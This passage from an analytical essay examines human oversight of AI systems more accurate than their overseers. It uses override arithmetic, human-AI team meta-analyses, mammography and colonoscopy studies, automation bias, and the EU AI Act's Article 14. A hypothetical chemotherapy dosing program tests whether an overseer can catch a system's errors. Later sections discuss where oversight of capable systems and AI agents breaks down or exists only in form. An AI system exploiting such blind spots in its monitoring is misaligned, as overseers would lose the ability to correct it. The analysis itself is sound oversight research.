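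If there are 100 requirements and the organiser judges each check correctly 90% of the time, she needs 332 passed checks in a row to accept a schedule. The paper gives the number as more than 300 and compares it with a budget of 20. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true schedule is then 0.9 multiplied by itself 332 times, which is almost zero. If she makes a mistake only once in 1,000 checks, she needs 299 of them, and the guaranteed chance is still only 74%, even if the model always answers adequately.

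An organiser with time for 332 checks would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks, than to check at random. If she is careful 90% of the time, she would miss a given conflict both times at most 1% of the time. Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim.

Multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices, is an example. To test whether a third table is their product, a person can multiply the original pair and the third table by the same random column of zeros and ones and see whether the results match. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with doing the whole multiplication by hand, given the same total effort. They assume people make mistakes more often in the longer calculation.

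| Review method | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|
| Whole multiplication by hand | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five random tests | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

If the reviewer wants to accept wrong products no more than 5% of the time and right ones at least 90% of the time, only the five random tests are guaranteed to meet both targets. This advantage depends on how tiring the long calculation is, and it disappears if the assumed mental load is halved.

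The paper acknowledges that these figures for human error are assumptions, and nobody has tested whether people can do such checks reliably. The error rates must also hold for every answer the model might give, including accurate answers that it presents in a way that makes them harder to check, so an average from a training course would not be enough.

Under this model, questioning a system can also feel like review without being review. Zhang and colleagues count a question as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it. If the clinician asks her program why it marked a scan as clear, it might give a fluent, sensible explanation that does not describe how it reached the reading, and it might give an equally sensible one for clearing a scan with a tumour. Unlike the conference organiser, she has no list of requirements that every wrong reading must break. Without a biopsy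 or another examination, she may have no question that a wrong reading is likely to fail.

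## What happens when people review systems more accurate than they are

A clinician who cannot test a program's reading can still overrule it when her own differs, as did the radiologist who tripled her hospital's errors. How much good or harm this does depends on how accurate the clinician and the program are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, its overseer does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that the cases the program gets wrong are no harder or easier for her than the rest. In 1,000 cases, she is right and the program is wrong in 40 (5% × 80%), and the program is right and she is wrong in 190 (95% × 20%). So she is right in 40 of their 230 disagreements, or about 17%. If she overrides the program whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 95%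 to 80%.

The odds get worse for the same overseer as the program improves.

| Accuracy of the program | Disagreements in 1,000 cases | Disagreements in which she is right | Extra errors if she always overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 290 | 120 (41%) | 50 |
| 95% | 230 | 40 (17%) | 150 |
| 99% | 206 | 8 (4%) | 190 |

Overriding the program improves accuracy in a group of cases only if the person is right more often than the program when they disagree. With two possible answers, either the person or the program must be right, so she has to be right in more than half of the disagreements. She can't do this across all disagreements when the program is more accurate overall, whether or not their errors are independent. Cases where they agree have the same outcome either way, so overriding the program in every disagreement lowers accuracy by exactly the gap between the two accuracies, which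 is 15 points here.

As with two people checking a face match, she adds less if she and the program make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. In that case, she might be right on only 10, rather than 40, of the program's 50 errors.

A reviewer can still improve on a more accurate program by choosing when to override it, but her confidence may be a poor guide to when she should. Suppose some scans look so plain to her that she reads them correctly 99% of the time, while the program is 95% accurate on them. She is right in about 84% of their disagreements, so overriding the program reduces errors. But if she feels just as sure about scans that she reads correctly only 90% of the time, she will be right in only about 32% of those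 disagreements.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary recall, and the clinician suspects a tumour on a scan that the program has cleared. Recalling the patient is worthwhile if the clinician has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. If her chance is 17%, she should recall the patient even though she is probably wrong. This argument is weaker in screening, where fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, because the clinician's chance of being right about a scan the program has cleared may be far below 17%.

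### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone and how well they did together. To compare very different tasks, it expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

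People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23, a small effect). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

An overseer is supposed to make an AI system safer than it would be without her, so the most important comparison for an oversight mandate is between the AI with an overseer and the AI alone. Studies that compare doctors using AI with doctors working alone instead measure whether the AI helps the doctors.

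Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In classifying bird images, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

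If the errors were independent, someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would have reached about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The participants came fairly close to that on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than if they had accepted every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, though it fits both results.

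*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) infers from the meta-analysis that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the data don't show this. In the experiments where the AI outperformed people, people still did much better with it than without it (g = 0.74). As a system becomes more accurate, people using it can improve and still fall further behind the system working alone.

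There are other reasons for caution. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the results apply more to overseers who approve each decision than to those who monitor a system and occasionally step in. The tasks researchers chose may also not resemble those in a hospital or a benefits office. And *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23.

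The pattern reappeared with generative AI. A follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis* covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). Among the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out 8 outliers among the 54 experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

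AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Individual figures could therefore be wrong, but two nearly separate sets of studies agree, so the shortfall is unlikely to be limited to older systems.

### Doctors with AI and AI without doctors

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with their usual resources alone or with a large language model as well. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

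The physicians who could use the model would probably have scored about 14 points higher by copying its answers. The scores don't show whether they failed to ask it the right questions or read its answers and disbelieved them. The format favoured the model, because the physicians could not examine the patient or ask further questions, and so had no information that it lacked.

Other studies have found that AI helps doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. This compares doctors with and without AI, so it does not show whether doctors using AI did better than the AI would have alone.

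*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled studies of AI alone, readers with AI and readers without it. Sensitivity, the share of fractures found, was 89% for AI alone, 88% for readers with AI and 83% for readers without it. Specificity, the share of unbroken bones correctly cleared, was 92% to 93% for all three. Only three studies tested readers with AI, but on these figures AI helped readers find more fractures, while adding a reader to the AI brought almost no improvement over the AI alone.

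Reviews of clinical studies suggest the same, though with less certainty. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which covers 52 studies, concludes that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and an AI together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a language model did not always beat the model alone, and they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Most such research measures answers to test cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually relied on short-term measures of task performance and seldom tracked patient outcomes.

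### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The largest exception is Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also used the program to help detect suspicious findings.

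*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse. It met that standard, because the confidence interval ran from 35% better to 18% worse.

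Radiologists screening women for cancer had a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from detecting more cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Finding more cancers is useful only if they would have caused harm, and the paper notes that most of the additional ones were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

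The trial is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most examinations. It didn't measure how much the radiologists added to the program, because no group had mammograms read by the program alone. A hospital would need such a group to find out whether its overseer makes the program safer, and few ethics committees would easily approve one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also points out that only one trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancer detection under randomised conditions.

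### Relying on a system too much or too little

Automation bias, which Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act mentions by name, leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from omission errors, in which she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. A radiologist makes a commission error if she recalls a healthy patient because the program marked a harmless shadow, and an omission error if she overlooks a visible tumour because the program marked nothing.

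Trained professionals can miss an automated system's mistakes or follow its wrong advice. A World Economic Forum article reports error rates of about 55% in flight-simulator studies in which pilots had the information they needed to catch the automation's mistake. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. The review also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. If so, automation bias is likely to be strongest for outputs that an overseer can't check.

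The opposite error is unwarranted distrust, also called algorithm aversion. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people sometimes ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation. In 1,000 cases with the 95% program, an overseer who always defers misses 40 chances to correct an error, while one who always trusts her own judgment adds 190 errors. With the 99% program, the figures are 8 and 198. Distrust therefore does more harm relative to deference as systems improve, at least when all errors are equally harmful.

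*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably subject to others. If a warning against this bias made a clinician overrule a more accurate program more often, without helping her choose when, her hospital's results would get worse.

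If an overseer accepts 99% of a very good program's readings, her approval record does not show whether she has stopped looking or has looked carefully and judged correctly that the program was right. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a related problem for enforcement. Proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision should have been, which is difficult or impossible for many of the decisions that people oversee.

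### Training, explanations and judging first

Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence that they help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 follow-up, AI improved people's performance over working alone more when they received explanations, though the researchers treat this as a pattern to test. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse when a model's answer was biased, and showing them its reasoning did not help.

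One reason may be that most participants never learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice trials and no feedback on the correct answers, and the median number of trials was 30. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition.

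When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30) but too uncertain to rule out zero gain. Feedback could plausibly help, because an explanation is more useful to someone who has seen which kinds of explanation accompany wrong answers. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways.

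If Berger and colleagues are right, a clinician who oversees a scan-reading program will find it hard to improve. She rarely learns whether she and the program were right to clear a scan. The hospital could help by having her practise on old scans with known outcomes, which would show her when she tends to be right in disagreements with the program.

There is less evidence on training. Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that a higher training level had a large protective effect in a simulation of breast cancer assessments, but it tested only about 20 radiology residents, who read text descriptions instead of images. Neither result shows that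 a course on automation bias would have the same effect. Laux and Ruschemeier think the bias is hard to combat because its technical, psychological, social and normative causes interact. They add that the provider must make awareness possible, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace.

Deployers control how much time reviewers have and how tedious their work is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops collected participants' experiences and did not establish which approach catches the most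 errors.

Another idea is to make the overseer commit to her own answer before she sees the system's, so that her judgment is independent. But in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI output together than when they judged first, possibly because people stick to an answer once they have given it. That would hurt most when the system is better than they are.

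Independent judgment may work better if the person who gives it doesn't also settle the disagreement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result, and the program served as a third reader. If the program's risk score passed a threshold, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading. It needs more staff time than the MASAI design, and the conference still has to decide which reading to accept, but the readings it compares were made independently.

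### Loss of skill

The arithmetic so far assumes that the overseer stays 80% accurate. If her accuracy falls to 75% because the program does most of the work, she will be right in about 14% of disagreements instead of 17%. The bigger loss may be that she gets worse at recognizing the disagreements in which she is right.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared examinations that doctors at Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Afterwards, the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of these unaided examinations. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the decline. But it does measure how well people perform without the system's help, which is what an oversight mandate relies on.

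Most experiments can't detect this loss of skill because they last one session and measure people while they use the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. An overseer's results could look excellent for years while her unaided ability declined, because the decline would affect her results only in cases the AI got wrong.

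The World Economic Forum article recommends regular work without the system, just as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. But if the system is more accurate than a clinician and she reads every tenth scan alone to stay in practice, those patients get less accurate readings. Practising on old scans avoids this and gives her the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend. It may not fully replace real work, since she might be less careful when her mistakes can't harm anyone.

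### Where a less accurate reviewer adds accuracy

An overseer can improve on a more accurate system if she makes different errors or has information it lacks. Mammography offers some evidence of different errors. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the older version of a program gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version did so for 93.5%. Both versions also gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. A high score is not a diagnosis, but these results suggest that human readers and the program might each help find cancers the other would miss.

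A hospital can use such differences by dividing the work instead of asking one person to review everything. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, whether measured against people alone or against whichever of the two did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* did not correct for the number of factors it tested, and other features of those experiments may explain the result. In the 2024 analysis, only 3 experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

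Reviewers have a more straightforward advantage when they have information the system lacks. Suppose a program reads 950 of 1,000 scans correctly and a clinician would read 800 correctly. For 100 of these patients, she has an earlier scan that the program cannot use. The program is right on 85 of the 100, and with the earlier scans she is right on 98. If she decides those cases and leaves the other 900 to the program, errors fall from 50 to 37, even though she is much less accurate overall.

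For the same reason, the benefits caseworker can improve on a good fraud score by calling the claimant, and an overseer's value can change even if her ability doesn't. If the next version of the program can compare a scan with an earlier one, the clinician may no longer do better on those 100 patients, and the hospital will have to find out again which cases she should decide.

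## Is a duty to oversee a more capable system incoherent?

Suppose a system eventually outperforms every available overseer on every kind of case, and none of them has information that it lacks. One might then doubt that a law can sensibly demand human oversight of it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The law requires effective human oversight.
2. Oversight is effective only if the overseer can tell the system's bad outputs from its good ones.
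3. If the system is capable enough, no available overseer can do this.
4. So nobody can perform the duty, or people perform it only in form.

*Human oversight of AI systems*, by the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło and published by In Principle, notes that critics of AI regulation regularly raise a version of this argument. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject or weaken one of the first three claims.

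A hypothetical program that sets chemotherapy doses is a good test case. In 100,000 doses, the best doctor in the hospital would make 300 serious errors, 20 of them fatal. The program makes only 5 serious errors, all of them fatal. It is safer than any doctor in the hospital, but its serious errors are more likely to kill the patient.

### What "effective" describes

The word "effective" in Article 14 of the AI Act could describe a person's ability, a feature of the product or a result. The argument that the duty is incoherent is much stronger if the word describes a result.

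*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the penalties that courts will enforce when AI needs human oversight, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. If that is enough, the hospital can easily comply, because the doctor can change any dose at the keyboard. The argument that the duty is incoherent then fails at its first step, but patients gain little from a power that requires no knowledge. The paper adds that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can.

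One could also treat effectiveness as a feature of the product, since Article 14 tells providers how to design their systems, and a regulator might then use a checklist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a particular setting. Its sample checklist items include a stop button and confirmation that the overseer knows she tends to trust AI too much. A provider could tick every item even if nobody can recognise the system's mistakes.

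*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By this standard, a doctor's oversight of the dosing program is effective only if fewer than 5 patients in 100,000 die.

Article 14 suggests an intermediate standard, since it requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively. A provider must therefore give its customers a system whose risks a suitable person could reduce by overseeing it, but it does not have to guarantee that she will catch every error. Smoke alarms are effective even though some people who have them die in fires. To show that the duty is incoherent, one would have to show that an overseer could not reduce the risk at all, not just that there are a few errors she can't catch.

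Wojdyło points out that the provider must make oversight possible and the deployer must assign it to competent people, but no provision expressly requires deployers to ensure that someone effectively oversees the system while they use it. Read literally, the Act might let a hospital use a system without oversight. He rejects this reading because it would defeat the purpose of the rules, and because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures. He is probably right, but the hospital's duty then depends heavily on what those instructions contain. If they require only a monthly review of error rates, the hospital may comply without anyone checking individual doses.

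### Whether the overseer must recognise bad outputs

Some official definitions support the second step. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight, for the purposes of its guidance, as monitoring an automated system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. An overseer who cannot tell good decisions from bad ones can hardly evaluate them.

But Article 14 aims to reduce risk, and overseers can do this in some ways without judging outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three kinds of oversight, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, they rely on the system selectively enough that people and AI together outperform either alone. A nurse who cannot calculate a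 dose can still manage a handover if the dosing program crashes, or stop a colleague from using it on a child when the instructions limit it to adults.

People can also do much of the oversight in advance. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents, which plan and carry out many actions with little supervision. Their main example is an agent that handles dozens of a research leader's messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she loses the benefit of using the agent, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may learn of a breach of confidence after the damage is done. They propose that before the agent starts, she set rules, values and escalation conditions, which state when it must hand a matter to her. She would then read its logs and revise the rules. They regard this as a complement to intervening during operation, and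 argue that it fits Article 14.

The hospital could also make the program hold any dose above the normal maximum until a doctor approves it. This rule would catch a tenfold overdose that a tired doctor might miss. However, people who write rules can guard only against failures they can imagine. Baum and colleagues list failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and discuss the danger that advance rules give only an illusion of control. A dose limit that nobody had adjusted for patients with kidney disease would be a failure of specification.

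Another reply is that only humans can understand the broader context in which a system operates and identify the risks. Wojdyło argues this in the In Principle article, though he concedes that AI systems may exceed human abilities in some areas. He offers no evidence for the claim, and it is doubtful that it holds for every AI system. A program that reads a patient's whole record may have more of the context than a doctor with five minutes.

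The reply is more convincing when the context raises a question that nobody asked the system. For example, a program may calculate the right dose of chemotherapy for a patient with a few months to live, but giving it to her would be wrong if she prefers to spend that time at home without it. Her doctor can learn her preference by talking to her, however good the program is at calculating doses.

But people may lose sight of such considerations once they have seen a system's answer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations in simulated decisions. People who respond this way often don't realise it. Similarly, a doctor who already has a precise dose on her screen may be less inclined to ask whether the patient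 wants treatment. The hospital could reduce this danger by requiring doctors to ask before anyone runs the program.

These replies show that an overseer can do useful work without recognising bad outputs. They do not cover a program that works normally, is used by the right person on a patient who wants treatment, and still gives the wrong dose. For this risk, the second step of the argument is correct.

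### Whether a better system defeats its overseer

Green gives a reason to accept the third step. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict more accurately than people, and then ask people to check the algorithms' quality. He quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task" for the human. He also claims that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one.

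An overseer plausibly cannot recognise a more capable system's errors in the predictions that Green writes about, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, but can recognise errors in checkable outputs such as a pair of prime factors. So a system's greater capability does not by itself mean that its overseer cannot recognise its errors.

The dosing program is equally accurate whether or not a pharmacist could catch its five fatal errors. They might be tenfold overdoses, which the pharmacist could spot by looking up the normal range, or ordinary doses that kill because the patient breaks the drug down unusually slowly, which nothing in her record shows.

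Suppose the doctor replaces 1,000 of the 100,000 doses with her own, and is as accurate on these as on any others. If the five errors are overdoses, suppose she catches four of them. If they look like ordinary doses, she can do no better than choose at random which doses to replace.

| Who sets 100,000 doses | Deaths, on average | Other serious injuries, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 20 | 280 |
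| Program alone | 5 | 0 |
| Program with doctor, errors are visible overdoses | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Program with doctor, errors look like ordinary doses | 5.15 | 2.8 |

When the program's errors are overdoses, the doctor is wrong 996 of the 1,000 times she distrusts it, but she still prevents almost four deaths. Most of her own errors are not fatal, so a needless intervention does far less harm than a missed overdose. But when the program's errors look like ordinary doses, her interventions cause slightly more deaths than they prevent, and they also injure other patients.

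It may be optimistic to assume that a doctor would catch four out of five overdoses. A doctor who reviews 50 doses a day would see a fatal error about once in 400 working days, and few people stay alert that long. A fixed dose limit would do better, and a doctor would only have to review the doses that exceeded it.

The third step is therefore true of one version of the program and false of the other, and the hospital may not know which version it has. At a rate of 5 fatal errors in 100,000 doses, a trial of 10,000 doses has about a 61% chance of producing no fatal errors. In that case, the hospital would have to appoint an overseer without having seen the kind of error she is supposed to catch.

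### Incoherent, impossible or prohibitive

The duty to oversee the program would be coherent even if nobody could pick out its five fatal doses. A law is incoherent if its requirements contradict each other, for example if it required hospitals to follow the program on every dose and also to let doctors change some of them. The AI Act requires accurate systems and people who can correct them, and a hospital can have both when the errors are visible.

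Green accuses some policies of "contradictory and circular logic". His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any.

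This is a good objection to the court's reasoning, but legislators can avoid the contradiction, for example by letting a score tip the balance in close cases while forbidding judges to rely on it alone. Green is right that governments like algorithms because they apply rules consistently, and human review because it allows exceptions. A law that provides some of each has to compromise, which is difficult but not contradictory.

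A coherent duty may still be impossible to perform. The Roman jurist Celsus wrote that there is no obligation to do the impossible, and lawyers still cite the maxim that the law does not compel impossibilities. After a death, the hospital could cite this maxim and argue that nobody could have known the dose was wrong, so no court should hold the hospital responsible for failing to notice.

The maxim helps the hospital less if it could have chosen not to use the program. Nobody can drive safely at 130 kilometres an hour in thick fog, but this doesn't excuse a driver who tries, because she could have slowed down or stayed at home. Similarly, if nobody can oversee a system effectively, a duty to do so amounts to a prohibition on using it, and the hospital can comply by not using it.

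Part of the AI Act may already work this way. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) concludes that high-risk AI agents cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If the paper is right, companies will not be allowed to sell such agents for high-risk uses once the requirements apply. The requirements would still be coherent, just as a crash test is coherent even though some cars fail it.

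Wojdyło discusses a strict reading of Article 14(4)(d), the clause on overriding outputs, under which overseers must always be able to reverse an output. This would ban every high-risk system whose outputs are irreversible, including many in medicine and critical infrastructure. He prefers a milder reading, under which the overseer must be able either to reverse the output or to decide beforehand not to use the system in that case. For irreversible outputs, this means a person must look at every case before the output takes effect.

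His example is a program that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. Since a student cannot get the lost exam back, someone must have time to examine each accusation before the program acts on it. He accepts that real oversight will slow some systems and may stop others altogether. He thinks providers should generally adapt their systems to the law, rather than regulators relaxing the law to suit the systems.

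A chemotherapy dose is also irreversible, so on his reading a doctor would have to look at all 100,000 doses in advance. She would then be aware of every dose, as he requires for real oversight. But if the fatal doses look ordinary, she would approve them too, because being aware of a decision does not help her prevent an error she cannot recognise.

If the law prohibited the dosing program in that case, doctors would set the doses, and there would be 15 more deaths and 280 more serious injuries for every 100,000 doses. It would be strange to read Article 14 as requiring this when its aim is to minimise risks to health, and the words "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) give a court some room to avoid that reading. Prohibition is easier to defend where people can manage without the system. If nobody could check the exam program's accusations, for example, the university could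 go back to human invigilators at a modest cost.

Doctors make their mistakes separately, but a faulty update could make the program repeat one fatal mistake in every hospital that uses it. The average of 5 deaths in 100,000 doses comes from past use and would not reflect this danger. A regulator might still reasonably refuse a system with a lower average death rate if nobody could limit the harm from its worst failure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* leaves open how the law should respond where meaningful oversight is not achievable.

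### Oversight that exists only in form

Lawmakers might also permit the system but end up with oversight that protects nobody. Green thinks this is the usual outcome. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

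Green finds that none of the three approaches has much empirical support. A person who simply approves the system's output satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions, and giving people discretion often makes decisions worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The documents that call for meaningful involvement don't define it, and Green argues that its usual components, such as the power to override and an explanation of the output, either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve. He acknowledges some evidence on the other side. Staff who used a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

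Green's more original claim is that ineffective oversight does harm. It reassures the public that a flawed tool is safe, so agencies can adopt tools that would otherwise meet resistance. It also lets agencies take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame employees for its failures. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

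Green argues that if a court would not allow a tool without human oversight, there is little evidence to justify allowing it with oversight. This is a useful test for any system, and it separates Detroit's facial recognition from the dosing program. Few people would let facial recognition make arrests unsupervised. On the figures above, the hospital could defend running the dosing program without a doctor, since it would kill a quarter as many patients as the hospital's best doctor, so oversight would not be lending credibility to a bad tool.

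The dosing program also shows the problem with judging human oversight by how often reviewers agree with a system. Under European and British guidance, regulators may treat a system's decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. Green objects that people usually override algorithms badly, so an agency that distrusts one should improve it or stop using it. A perfect reviewer of the dosing program would agree with it 99,995 times out of 100,000. If a regulator took that rate as evidence that she wasn't really reviewing the doses, she could lower it only by rejecting correct ones, which would make patients worse off.

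Only the part of Green's critique about blame still applies in this case. When one of the five patients dies, the record will have a doctor's signature under the dose. Green notes that this would be a problem even if human oversight worked well, because managers and vendors would still find it easier to deflect responsibility for choosing the system. He would rather regulate that choice directly than rely on the person at the end of the process.

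Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when companies and commentators mention a "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing its drawbacks. The law has sometimes encouraged this. Some of the GDPR's protections apply only when a decision is solely automated, so a company can avoid them by involving a person. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a similar reason to mention one. The European Commission dropped that proposal from its work programme in February 2025.

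The phrase "in the loop" is also ambiguous, as they point out. A person kept in the loop by colleagues receives information and usually need not act on it, while a person in a control loop gives instructions that change what a machine does. A patient who reads that a doctor is "in the loop" cannot tell whether the doctor has to approve the dose or is only informed of it.

Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. Suppose the hospital's leaflet says a doctor checks every dose for safety. If the program's errors are visible overdoses, the claim is fair, because the doctor cuts deaths from 5 to about 1. If the errors look like ordinary doses, the leaflet is humanwashing, even if she examines every dose conscientiously. The hospital could not know that the claim was true without testing her on the kind of errors the program makes.

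### Reasons for human involvement other than accuracy

A person may also have an effect that error rates don't measure. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine possible roles for a human in an automated process and urge policymakers to decide which roles they want filled before requiring a human. Besides correcting the system, a person may act as a backup in emergencies, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take responsibility for it.

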